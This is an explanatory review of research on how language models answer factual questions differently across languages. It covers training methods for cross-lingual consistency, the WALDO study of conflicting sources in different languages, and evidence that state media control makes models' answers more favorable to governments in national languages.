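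Part of Llama's gap comes from a tendency to answer "true" in Korean. It answered "true" to 88% of the true Korean statements, but also to about 71% of the false ones with a related subject. Averaging its accuracy on true and false statements offsets much of this tendency and gives 70.5% in German and 58.9% in Korean. This difference of about 12 points, less than half the headline gap, is a better estimate of how much worse the model distinguishes true from false in Korean.

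Qwen 3 14B instead tended to reject statements. It accepted only 21.6% of true statements in Korean, so its high rejection rate for false ones doesn't show that it is reliable. Park and colleagues make this point about Qwen, and it applies equally to Llama's high score on true statements.

The models were also no better at rejecting absurd statements than plausible ones. In 59 of 80 comparisons, accuracy was equal or higher on the plausible ones. Park and colleagues suggest that models depend on how familiar a combination of names is and respond erratically to strange ones. Some statements labelled false may be true, because the researchers checked only that they were missing from Wikidata, which is incomplete. Such errors cannot explain the gap between German and Korean, because the statements were the same in both languages. Translation errors might explain some of it, as the researchers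 could check Gemini's sentences in only four of the eight languages. Llama 3.1 also does not officially support Korean or Japanese.

### Where the answers diverge

The methods so far compare only what a model writes. Wang and colleagues examined the internal states of two open-weight models, LLaMA2 7B (32 layers) and BLOOM 560M, while the models answered questions from a set of 2,619 facts in up to 12 languages. They used a technique called the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state after each layer into words, as if that layer were the last. This let them track how highly the correct answer ranked after each layer, both in English and in the language of the question.

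They also compared internal states for pairs of questions, with one question in each language. Some pairs asked the same question, such as the capital of Canada. Others paired the capital of Canada with the capital of Spain, or with the official language of Spain. In LLaMA2, the states for different kinds of question separated at around layer 9, so the model had begun to process what the question was asking for. From layer 12, the states for different countries also separated, as the model worked out the specific answer. The states for the same question stayed similar across languages until about layer 28, when the model began to turn the answer into words of a particular language.

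Even when the final answer was wrong, the correct one had usually risen in the ranking through the middle layers. A wrong answer in the language of the question then overtook it in the last few layers. In the Canadian example, the model reached "Ottawa" in English and then produced the Chinese word for Toronto.

The two models are old and small. About 90% of LLaMA2's training text was English, so it is unsurprising that English words dominated its middle layers. In BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, words from several European languages appeared there. von Rad and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in a newer model, OLMo 2 7B, which produced "London" internally but did not convert it into the Spanish "Londres", though OLMo 2 was also trained mainly on English. The average rankings do not show what share of all wrong answers arises in the last layers.

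Wang and colleagues tested their explanation by skipping those layers. They took 25 questions of each type that the model had answered correctly and used them to fit a simple linear function:

final state ≈ W × state after an earlier layer + b

Within each language, W and b were the same for every type of question. Replacing everything after layer 30 of LLaMA2 with the function raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1%. In BLOOM, the function raised it from 43.2% to 51.7%. Consistency also improved in both models. The correct answer must therefore have been recoverable from the earlier state in at least some of the failed cases. Translating the questions into English and the answers back lowered accuracy to 53.9% in LLaMA2 and 28.0% in BLOOM, so it worked less well than replacing the later layers.

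### Editing a fact in one language

If languages share a single stored fact, changing it in one language should change it in all of them. Qi and colleagues tested this in a 2023 study with six statements in BLOOM. For one statement, they edited the model's parameters to make it output, in English, that Steve Jobs had worked for Microsoft, then compared the probabilities of "Microsoft" and "Apple" in other languages. Microsoft's share of their combined probability was 88% in Spanish and 76% in Vietnamese, but only 19% in Hungarian and 9% in Greek. Spanish and Vietnamese also had much higher RankC scores with English than Hungarian and Greek did.

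Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, ran the same kind of test on a much larger scale. They collected about 35,000 facts in 13 languages and studied models with 7 billion parameters. For each language, they chose 500 facts that a model knew, edited the model to give a plausible false answer to each, and checked whether the false answer appeared in the other languages.

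Edits to a fact carried over mainly between languages with the same script, such as French and Italian or Russian and Ukrainian. When BLOOM answered a question correctly in one language, it also did so in a language with a different script 36% of the time on average, but an edit carried over only 8.4% of the time. The model had apparently learned many of these facts separately in each language, and its answers agreed because the facts were the same.

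The models also answered different questions correctly in different languages. On average, they answered 42.5% of the questions correctly in at least one language, but only 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% across all 13. Perfect sharing of knowledge between languages would therefore have raised accuracy in the best language by about half.

This is compatible with the finding that the middle layers work in a space common to all languages, because the two studies examine different parts of the process. A model could find the same answer through separate stored associations and then represent it in the same way. An edit may also fail to spread because the model does not connect the Hindi spelling of a name with the English one, even if it stores the fact only once. That would fit the ECLeKTic result that leaving names in their original spelling recovered much of the lost accuracy.

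Shared spelling seems to matter. In the 2023 study, RankC correlated strongly with the share of tokens that two languages had in common, at 0.69 to 0.74 across 53 languages and three models, but at only 0.28 to 0.40 with how closely the languages are related. BLOOM correctly gave London as David Cameron's place of work in Russian but answered Moscow in Ukrainian. The two languages are closely related and use the same script, but the two questions shared few tokens. Languages with the same script can still produce different answers, as happened in the Steve Jobs test with Hungarian, which was not among BLOOM's official training languages.

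Together, these results suggest that a model can fail in at least two ways. It may not connect a name in the question with what it has learned, or it may find the answer but fail to express it. Skipping the last layers can help only with the second problem.

### Training for consistency

Post-training can change how a model answers without teaching it new facts. The method of Liu and colleagues, direct consistency optimization (DCO), needs the same questions and candidate answers in two or more languages, but it does not need to know which answers are correct. It trains the model toward this target:

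new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × (old probability in the other language)^β

Setting β to 1 for both languages gives them equal weight. Suppose a model gives three candidates probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% in Swahili, and 10%, 80% and 10% in English. Multiplying each pair and rescaling gives about 12%, 81% and 7% in both languages. The combined result favors the English answer because the model is more confident in English.

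This raises accuracy if confident answers are more often correct. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 14B's probabilities were much more concentrated when it answered correctly. After joint training on 12 languages, the model's RankC on academic questions rose by 10.6 points, its accuracy in English by 4.0 and its accuracy in other languages by 9.6. Aya Expanse 8B gained 5.3 points in RankC but only 0.5 in accuracy.

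A test with English and Swahili shows how agreement and accuracy can move apart. The researchers varied β to control which language changed more.

| Training on English and Swahili | RankC | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4 | | |
| Equal weights | 59.2 | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| English moves toward Swahili | 59.5 | −11.7 | +0.2 |
| Swahili moves toward English | 56.6 | slight gain | +4.2 |

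The setting with the highest consistency did by far the most damage. A developer who looked only at RankC would have chosen it.

The 2026 comparison by Qi and colleagues, which shares several researchers with the DCO study, tested DCO against three other approaches. One trains the model to prefer its English answer in every language. Another uses the majority answer across languages instead. The third, INCLINE, shifts the model's internal states toward those for English while it answers, without changing its parameters. The table shows changes for Qwen 2.5 7B, with RankC first and accuracy second.

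| Method | BMLAMA facts | Academic questions | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCO | +15.6 / +15.0 | +8.9 / +2.5 | +10.1 / +5.2 |
| English answer | +21.0 / +18.1 | +1.2 / −0.3 | −1.4 / −13.4 |
| Majority answer | +2.3 / +2.1 | +2.4 / +1.2 | +0.6 / 0.0 |
| INCLINE | −3.2 / −2.8 | −0.1 / 0.0 | −0.3 / −0.4 |

DCO and the majority method both improved consistency for every model and test, but DCO's gains were much larger. Preferring the English answer worked very well when the answers were words and poorly when they were option letters. The majority method often rewarded mistakes, because only 39% to 60% of the majority answers used for training were correct, depending on the model and test.

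Even with DCO, higher consistency did not always bring higher accuracy. Training Gemma 3 4B on English and one other language at a time raised its RankC on academic questions by 12.1 points but lowered its accuracy by 0.4.

The gains also depended on the form of the questions. Training on BMLAMA facts barely improved consistency on academic multiple-choice questions, while training on common-sense multiple-choice questions raised it by 4 to 7 points. Liu and colleagues had reported better transfer, with gains of about 11 points after training on a single school subject, but their training and test questions came from the same multiple-choice test. These results give developers little reason to expect DCO to make a model consistent in general.

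Sometimes the answers should differ. A model asked whether to tip at a restaurant might reasonably say yes in English and no in Japanese. Qi and colleagues found little sign that training for consistency erased such differences on multiple-choice questions. In free-form answers about everyday life, accuracy in languages other than English fell in several cases, by at most 4.3 points.

### PolyFact: four training methods compared

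von Rad and colleagues built PolyFact to compare training methods on the same material. It contains 58,807 facts from Wikidata, each as a multiple-choice question in 12 languages. They used most of it to train OLMo 2 7B, which learned mainly from English, and Qwen 2.5 7B, which learned from a more multilingual mixture.

Besides DCO, they tried ordinary training on the correct answers and CM-Align, which uses the model's English responses as a guide for other languages. Their own method uses reinforcement learning. The model makes eight attempts at each fact, answering in all 12 languages each time. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong option earns nothing, and a reply that matches none of the options loses half a point. An attempt earns a bonus point if every answer in it is correct. The method compares rewards across languages, which concentrates training on facts that the model gets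 right in some languages and wrong in others.

The free-form column covers questions from *Lost in Multilinguality*, for which the model must write its own answer. The multiple-choice column covers the nine high-resource languages. Rows after each baseline show the change from it in points.

| Model and method | Multiple-choice accuracy | RankC | Free-form accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, before training | 46.7 | 57.3 | 24.6 |
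| Correct answers | +4.1 | −0.6 | +1.3 |
| DCO | +0.9 | +5.9 | +6.3 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 | +1.6 | +11.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | +2.7 | −0.1 | +8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, before training | 54.2 | 62.4 | 47.7 |
| Correct answers | +6.9 | +3.3 | +2.8 |
| DCO | +5.2 | +5.9 | −0.6 |
| CM-Align | +2.9 | +1.1 | +5.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | +5.2 | +1.6 | +9.4 |

No method was best on every measure. Training on correct answers improved multiple-choice accuracy the most, and DCO improved consistency the most. For free-form answers, which are closest to ordinary use, CM-Align worked best for OLMo and reinforcement learning worked best for Qwen. This makes sense because using English as a guide helps a model whose knowledge is mostly in English more than one that already handles several languages well.

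DCO made Qwen much more consistent at choosing answers from a list but no better at answering without one. The researchers suggest that DCO mainly shifts probability among the answers listed in the prompt. This is a serious limitation, since the strongest evidence for DCO comes from tests that supply candidate answers.

Reinforcement learning also helped in languages that were not part of the training. OLMo's free-form accuracy rose from 13.3% to 19.2% across ten such languages, with large gains in Catalan, Dutch and Vietnamese and a small loss in Greek. In Arabic, which was part of the training, accuracy rose from 7.9% to 20.7%.

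Additional pretraining on translated texts did not help. OLMo's multiple-choice accuracy stayed almost unchanged and Qwen's fell, while free-form accuracy fell by 7.5 points in OLMo and 8.8 in Qwen. Training on more text in other languages can evidently disrupt how a model answers, even when the text is relevant.

### Steering a model while it answers

Steering adjusts a model's internal state while it runs, without changing its parameters. Manev used it to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The method pairs an answer the model tends to give in English with one it tends to give in the other language, and computes the difference between the internal states they produce. Adding this difference to the model's internal state as it answers pushes it toward the answers it tends to give in the other language.

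Manev compared steering to two other methods: instructing the model to answer from the perspective of someone from the relevant language group, and training a small set of additional parameters. On questions where the model's preferred answers differed between languages, all three methods usually brought the English answers closer to the other language's. In one version of the test, the distance between English and German answers fell from 0.52 to 0.40 with the instruction, 0.44 with steering and 0.46 with the added parameters.

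Steering had the worst side effects. One Bulgarian setting made the results worse for 182 ordinary facts and better for 36, and a Spanish setting made them worse for 234 and better for 58. The instruction barely affected ordinary facts, but on cultural questions it raised the share of answers typical of the other language's culture from 33% to 86%. Steering left that share almost unchanged.

Reducing the distance to German answers is useful only if those answers are better or suit the user better. Manev mainly measured this distance rather than whether the answers were correct. Because the dataset includes facts with several valid answers, the experiment shows that a model's preference among them is easy to change, but not that steering corrects mistakes.

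Agreement alone can be misleading because it can rise while accuracy falls. In a 2026 comparison, Qi and colleagues fitted INCLINE to Aya Expanse 8B using BMLAMA facts, then tested the model on four-option academic questions. RankC rose by 26.5 points, while accuracy fell by 27.2 points to about the level of guessing. The model had begun to pick the same option letter for nearly every question in every language.

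### Agreement on a wrong answer

Most failures would be harder to spot than that one. DCO moves each language toward the answers the model gives most confidently, and some of those are wrong. In the example with three candidates, the English favorite, at 80%, might be wrong and the Swahili favorite, at 40%, correct. Training would then replace the correct Swahili answer with the English mistake, removing the disagreement between languages that might have alerted someone to the error.

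PolyFact includes a direct measure of this risk. Von Rad and colleagues counted both the facts that a model gets right in all 12 languages and those on which it is consistently wrong in all 12. For OLMo, DCO raised the share of consistently correct facts from 1.7% to 6.4% and the share of consistently wrong ones from 1.5% to 4.1%, so more than a third of the added consistency was agreement on wrong answers. For Qwen, the correct share rose by 6.5 points and the wrong share by 1.3.

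In Qwen, the two methods that used an answer key increased the share of facts that were right in all 12 languages without increasing consistently wrong answers. Training on correct answers raised that share by 3.4 points, and reinforcement learning raised it by 2.4. However, von Rad and colleagues warn that training on an error in the Wikidata answer key could spread it to every language.

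## When sources in two languages contradict each other: the WALDO experiment

A model's memory matters less when it is given the right text, as in the ECLeKTic hint experiment. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have search modes in which they answer from retrieved web pages (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *DRAGged into Conflicts*). But a search usually returns several pages, and if they contradict each other, the model has to choose between them or tell the user that they disagree.

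Sources in different languages often contradict each other. According to *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (Cappa, Kong and colleagues, 2025), Wikipedia's language editions contain factual inconsistencies partly because they develop independently of one another. Contradictions also occur within a single edition. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 23 of 700 random facts from English Wikipedia (3.3%) conflicted with something else in it.

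### How WALDO works

In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built WALDO to test whether the language of a question decides which source a model follows. They started with edits made since 2020 to Wikipedia articles in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Bengali. They used filters and a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to look for edits that added a fact still missing from the English article on the same subject. Only about 0.3% qualified. One added that the official YouTube channel of Cinnamoroll, a Japanese cartoon character, opened on March 3, 2023.

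For each fact, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote matching questions and answers in the source language and in English. It also made a second version of each English article that gave a false version of the fact, for example that the channel opened on April 7, 2023. Another model checked that the altered article supported the false answer. This produced about 12,000 pairs of questions.

Each model then received the source-language article and the English one in random order. It answered the same question once in the source language and once in English, with the articles unchanged, so a systematic difference between the answers must come from the language of the question. To keep models from answering from memory, the researchers used only facts dated after a model's training data ended, and only questions that the model got wrong in both languages without the articles. This left 5,129 questions for GPT-4o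 but 968 for GPT-5.5, so comparisons between models are rough.

The main measure is the agreement gap:

agreement gap = % of original answers when asked in the source language − % of original answers when asked in English

The original answer is the one in the source-language article. If a model gives it for 80 of 100 questions asked in Japanese and for 25 of the same questions asked in English, the gap is 55 points. When the articles conflict, a model that always followed the article in the language of the question would have a gap of 100 points. A model whose answers didn't depend on the language of the question would have a gap of zero, even if it always repeated the error planted in the English article.

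### Missing facts and conflicting facts

When the English article merely lacked the fact, the five larger commercial models usually found it in the other document, whatever the language of the question. The three open-weight models had gaps of 12.1 to 18.2 points. Each has only 8 billion parameters, which may well be the reason.

When the articles conflicted, all eight models tended to follow the document in the language of the question. The table gives averages over the five source languages.

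| Model | Gap when the English article lacks the fact | Original answer in a conflict, asked in source language | Original answer in a conflict, asked in English | Gap in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 82.4 | 13.3 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.3 | 89.5 | 21.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.1 | 68.8 | 16.0 | 52.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.3 | 81.7 | 29.3 | 52.4 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 18.2 | 63.3 | 11.0 | 52.3 |
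| GPT-4.1 | 3.5 | 80.0 | 28.5 | 51.4 |
| GPT-4o | 5.5 | 69.5 | 18.8 | 50.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.0 | 75.6 | 27.3 | 48.3 |

GPT-5.5's gap of 68.3 means that on at least 68 of every 100 questions, it gave the original answer in the source language but not in English. Poor reading can't explain this, because the model had almost no gap when only one document contained the fact. It also usually cited the article written in the question's language, doing so for 90% of source-language questions and 80% of English questions.

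The average gap was smallest for French, at about 44 points, and largest for Chinese, at about 65. French is the only one of the five that shares an alphabet with English, but five languages are too few to show that script is the reason.

### Checking the explanation

In the main experiment, the false fact was always in the English article, which could have distorted the results if models found the planted sentences more or less convincing than the real ones. Ki and colleagues therefore swapped the two versions, putting the original fact in the English article and the false one in the other. The gaps reversed direction, as they should if models follow the language of the question, and were still 45 to 65 points wide. When both articles had the same fact, the gap nearly disappeared for every model except Aya Expanse.

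The preference also held in a more realistic setting. For 100 questions, the researchers added four pages from a web search, two in each language. When the sources conflicted, GPT-5.5's gap was 68.1 points, almost the same as before.

They also looked for other explanations in the three open-weight models, including the length and order of the documents and whether a question concerned local culture. None had a consistent effect, but some of these checks were too small to rule out an effect. In Korean, for example, Aya Expanse's gap was 26 points smaller on local topics than on general ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

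WALDO also starts after the search has finished. According to *All Languages Matter* (2026), the step that ranks search results favors English and the language of the question. In ordinary use, a page in a third language that contradicts the others may therefore never reach the model.

### Planted conflicts and real disputes

The harder problem is that a language model invented the conflicts. It changed one detail, kept the tone of an encyclopedia and left no clue about which version was right. Real disagreements usually come with clues, since one page may be older, cite a better source or come from a government office. WALDO therefore shows what models do when they have little besides language to judge by, but it provides little evidence of how they would treat a real dispute.

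The instructions also left models little room to mention a conflict, since they asked for a single sentence that cited the most relevant document. Another experiment suggests that such restrictions only partly explain why models don't mention conflicts. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) hid two contradictory sentences in collections of news articles in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. For example, the sentences might give different names for the singer of an invented band. Twelve models then had to name the singer. In the shortest collections, of about 1,000 words, GPT-5.2 gave only one name in each of its 2,400 attempts. The instructions had asked for just a name. When the researchers removed that request in a smaller set of trials, models reported more of the contradictions but still missed a large majority.

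Östling and Kurfalı also swapped the languages of the two sentences to see whether the answer would change. Several models favored the sentence in the language of the question, and most avoided the Russian one. They conclude that something other than language decided at least 90% of cases, which would make language far less important than in WALDO. But that figure appears to be a mistake, because it compares the count for one pair of languages with 1,200 comparisons, the total for all ten pairs. Each pair had only 120. In the most extreme case, English and Russian with GPT-5 mini, language decided 97 of them, or 81%. The share was lower for other combinations, but the two studies disagree much less than they seem to.

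Results from real disputes are more encouraging. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) asked models which country 251 disputed territories belong to and supplied Wikipedia passages in 49 languages. Without passages, answers from Cohere's Command-R agreed across languages 64.2% of the time. Agreement rose to 74.3% with passages in the language of the question and to 78.7% with passages in all the relevant languages. GPT-4o, however, became slightly less consistent when it had passages only in the language of the question. Li and colleagues suggest that worries about conflicts between sources in different languages may be overstated, at least with a source as reliable as Wikipedia.

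The WALDO experiment can't settle how models handle contradictory sources, because the models seldom faced a direct contradiction. Only about a fifth of the passages discussed who owned the territory, and many of those were neutral. The models tested are also old. In one case, GPT-4o read the same neutral English passage about the Spratly Islands and answered "Vietnam" in Vietnamese and "China" in Chinese, which may reflect a political slant learned in training. More balanced documents would not have prevented this difference.

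### Two repairs

Ki and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the preference in the open-weight models. One was to switch off a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The researchers identified heads that pushed a model toward the document in the language of the question, then disabled eight of them. This narrowed the agreement gap by an average of 4.8 points, while disabling eight random heads narrowed it by 1.3 or 2.1 points, depending on the method. The preference evidently depends on more than a few heads.

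The other repair trains a small set of additional parameters, rewarding the original answer when the question is in English and, in one version, also penalizing the planted one. Llama's gap fell from 63.0 percentage points to 1.5, Qwen's from 59.0 to 1.4 and Aya Expanse's from 58.8 to 0.9. Llama's drop of 61.5 percentage points is a reduction of about 98%, though Ki and colleagues describe it as a reduction of up to 61.5%.

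This success is less useful than it looks because the training requires someone to know in advance which answer is right. The right answer was also always in the same document, so a model could close the gap by learning to reject the English article's answer. When the roles were swapped, training again nearly closed the gap, and one trained version of Llama gave the original answer at least 92% of the time in both languages. Since neither article indicated which version was true, the models had probably learned where the false fact would be or how planted sentences tend to be worded. Neither pattern would help when two sources written in good faith disagree.

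### What a model should do

Favoring sources in the user's language is often sensible. *MLAIRE* (2026) cites research showing that people prefer search results in the language they searched in, and in its own tests, models answered more accurately when the supplied passage was in the language of the question. A Korean speaker can also check a Korean page more easily than a French one. The preference can cause harm only when the sources disagree. A Korean speaker and an English speaker may then get different dates for the same event, and neither has any reason to doubt the answer.

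Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, explain why no fixed rule for choosing a source can work everywhere. They score a correct answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and a refusal to choose as 0. If an answer has probability *q* of being correct, then:

expected score of answering = *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1

Answering is worthwhile only if *q* is above one half. Suppose a model always follows the document in the language of the question. Its score averages 0.4 per question if that document is right in 70% of conflicts, and −0.4 if it is right in only 30%. The local-language article may well be better on local television and worse on foreign medical research, so the same rule could help on some questions and hurt on others. In WALDO, nothing favors either document, so *q* is about one half and choosing a side scores no better on average than declining to choose.

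Pham and Tran tested conflicts between a document and a model's memory, but the argument also applies to conflicts between two documents. They also note that the size of a disagreement doesn't indicate which side is right. To judge that, a model needs evidence about each source and an estimate of how reliable such sources usually are.

Models do use some evidence of this kind. Schuster (2026) tested 13 open-weight models in English in *Whose Facts Win?* and found that they trusted governments and newspapers more than individuals and social media. But repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference. This could be a particular problem across languages, because an error copied onto many English pages might outweigh a single correct page in Bengali.

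The right response also depends on why the sources differ. Cattan and colleagues had experts label the search results for 458 questions. If one page is out of date, as with the number of countries that recognize same-sex marriage, the model should give the newest figure. If a source is wrong, the model should ignore it. If experts disagree, the model should describe the debate. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded appropriately to conflicting opinions in only 36.2% of cases, but in 73.3% when it first had to name the type of conflict. With this extra step, appropriate responses to questions without any conflict fell slightly, from 78.4% to 74.7%. A common mistake on such questions was to express doubt about a settled answer.

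A separate checking step also helped models detect contradictions in tax problems. In *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), four models flagged 75% to 83% of contradictions when asked to check the information. When asked to solve the problem, they usually answered despite the contradictions, declining in at most 15% of these cases.

Telling a model to mention disagreements may not be enough, at least for very small models. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave a model with 0.8 billion parameters two contradictory documents and told it to describe any conflict before answering. It did so only 35.3% of the time. Inside the model, the signal for which document it would follow was separate from the signal for whether it would mention the conflict. A repair that changes which source the model follows, as both of Ki and colleagues' repairs do, may therefore leave the user just as unaware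 of the conflict.

When the model can't tell which source is right, it can still give a short, useful answer. For example, it could say that the Japanese article gives March 3 and the English one April 7, and link to both. Readers can also see such differences without a chatbot. *WikiGap* (2025) describes an interface that shows English Wikipedia readers the facts that appear only in other language editions.

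## Questions about governments in English and in the national language

When documents conflict, models tend to follow the one written in the language of the question. Without documents, they rely on what they learned from their training text, and governments have shaped much of the text about politics. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State media control influences large language models* that state control of a country's media already makes models' answers more favorable to its government, especially in the country's own language.

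The researchers tested for state influence on language models in six studies, five of them about China. They propose that a government controls what newspapers print, websites copy the text, developers collect it for training, and the resulting models give answers more favorable to that government. The makers of commercial models don't publish enough about their training data for anyone to trace a document through all these steps, so each study tests only part of the process. The researchers accept that each result could have another explanation, but argue that state influence best explains all six together.

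### State media in the training data

The researchers started with about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and about 199,000 Chinese articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of President Xi Jinping. They searched for copies of this text in CulturaX, an open collection of training data derived from Common Crawl. A web document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the cutoff. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

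About 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of the total, matched state wording. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Among those that mentioned soccer or the weather, it was close to the overall rate. State wording is therefore most common in the text that would teach a model about Chinese politics.

A match does not mean that the whole document is propaganda, because many of the documents combined unrelated items from one web page, and some shared only stock official phrases with the state articles. The researchers report 41 times as many matches as documents from Chinese Wikipedia, but this compares text copied anywhere on the web with the pages of a single site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12.

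Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. A developer who blocked all those sites would still collect about 2.7 million of the 3.1 million.

The researchers tested whether commercial models had also learned from state media. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of the state articles and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the continuation nearly matched the original. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

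A model could complete a phrase it had never seen if only one ending were plausible. The researchers tested this by measuring the entropy of each opening:

entropy = − sum over all endings of p × log(p)

Here p is the share of cases in which a given ending follows the opening in a large sample of Chinese web text. The entropy is zero if the same ending always follows, as it did for 44% of the ordinary phrases but only 6.5% of the state phrases. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, so memorization is the better explanation. However, a model can memorize a slogan from a critical article that quotes it, and completing a slogan is different from giving a favorable answer about the government.

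### Adding state media to a model's training

To measure the effect on answers, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model that had seen very little Chinese, on three different sets of text. One version was trained on the government-scripted articles, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, chosen to be similar in topic, year and length, and the third on general Chinese web text with the matches removed. All three then received the same short post-training in English. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version that had received only the post-training.

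After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer in Chinese was the more favorable one almost 80% of the time. Training on the other two kinds of text also made answers more favorable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on general web text both answered yes. The version trained on scripted articles answered no and called China a democracy.

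This is the best evidence of cause and effect in the six studies. Unscripted articles on similar topics had a weaker effect, so the scripted text must have had an effect beyond that of Chinese news in general.

The effect may differ in size in commercial models. One of the journal's reviewers objected that those models are trained on state media mixed with neutral and critical text, while this small model was trained on almost uniform text. The researchers also acknowledge in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that documents added recently in training have more influence. The effect shrank when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese. Commercial developers are likely to include some Chinese in post-training, so the effect in their models may well be smaller.

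The extra training changed answers most in Chinese. It also affected answers in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which both share some tokens with Chinese, and it had some effect in English. If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, they should describe the Chinese government more favorably in Chinese than in English.

### Chinese and English answers from commercial models

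The researchers first tested this prediction with human annotators. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, including whether Xi Jinping is a good leader and whether China's legislature is a "rubber stamp". They then translated the answers so that each pair was in one language and the nine annotators wouldn't know which was which. On 70 questions about China, the annotators judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favorable 75.3% of the time.

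On 191 questions about other countries, they chose the Chinese answer 52.8% of the time, close to chance, so GPT-3.5 was not simply more complimentary in Chinese. That average combines some questions on which the Chinese answer clearly won with others on which it clearly lost.

A larger test of four models, with 828 questions about six countries, suggests a reason. GPT-4o and Claude Opus judged the answers. The table shows how often the answer in Chinese to a question about China was more favorable than the answer in English.

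| Model | Chinese answer more favorable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

For Russia and North Korea, the Chinese-language answer was more favorable in 53.5% to 77.8% of cases, while there was no clear pattern for the United States and Britain. This fits the researchers' explanation, since Chinese state media also defend other authoritarian governments. The more capable model from each company had the larger gap between languages.

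These percentages measure how often one answer is more favorable, but not by how much. A model whose Chinese answers were always slightly more favorable would score 100%.

The questions in these tests were blunt, and ordinary users might ask different ones, so the researchers repeated the comparison with real questions. They used 822 ChatGPT prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models were again more favorable in Chinese. In a sample of 98 conversations about Chinese politics, 46 users wanted the model to write something, such as a school essay, and 29 wanted information or an opinion. Some of the slant may therefore reach people who never used the chatbot.

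A reviewer found the language difference unsurprising, because models reflect their training text. Waight and colleagues replied that the difference had been far from certain to appear. The same parameters produce answers in every language, and post-training in one language can change behavior in others, so either could have evened out the difference. The tests show that neither removed it completely, but they can't show how much of it comes from state media. People writing in Chinese might describe China more warmly even without government control, and developers might have post-trained their models differently in the two languages.

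### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state media control causes the difference, it should also appear in other countries with a controlled press. The researchers looked for countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Most Turkmen text probably comes from Turkmenistan, for example, whereas writers abroad produce much of the Spanish text about any one Spanish-speaking country. They found 37 such countries and asked four GPT and Claude models about 134 questions on each country, once in English and once in the national language.

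The less free a country's press, the more often answers were more favorable in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, such as Norway and Estonia, the two Claude models' answers differed little between languages, while the GPT models tended to be less favorable in the national language. The pattern was much weaker for questions about individual leaders. The researchers think this is because Claude is generally reluctant to judge politicians.

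Countries without a free press differ from Norway in many other ways. Some of their languages, such as Tajik and Turkmen, have little text online, and a model might give bland, polite answers about any government in a language it handles poorly. To test this explanation, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages. Answers about the United States did not follow the pattern, so general politeness is unlikely to explain it. The result also held when they replaced the press freedom index with other measures of censorship and media freedom.

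The evidence is correlational, as UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* stresses. National pride could make people write more favorably about their own government in some countries than in others, and none of the checks rules this out. The study shows that the Chinese result fits a wider pattern, but the causal evidence still comes mainly from the experiment with Llama.

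These results could arise without anyone intending them. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, says in the university's statement that they are not evidence that AI companies tried to please these governments, or that the governments controlled their media with chatbots in mind. But she expects governments to have more reason to do so in future.

### GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

Companies had retired most of the tested models by the time the paper appeared in May 2026, so the researchers reran their studies on newer ones. GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest model, again gave more favorable answers in the national languages of countries with less press freedom, this time across 38 countries. Across the newer models, the correlation between press freedom and favorable answers was −0.89. The newer models also completed more of the memorized state-media phrases than the older ones.

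The rerun makes it much less likely that the findings were peculiar to old models. It can't establish what causes them, because it uses the same correlational comparison between countries.

The rerun does make the comparison between Chinese and English cleaner, because it leaves out every question that a model refused in either language. In the original test, a refusal usually lost to a real answer, according to *Model Audit*, a page on the researchers' companion website. If a model refused more often in English, its Chinese answers could have seemed more favorable for that reason alone.

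DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, had only a small gap between the two languages because its English answers already praised the Chinese government. Its Chinese answer was more favorable in 59% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. In English, it described China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy", an official slogan, and its legal system as "fundamentally fair and just".

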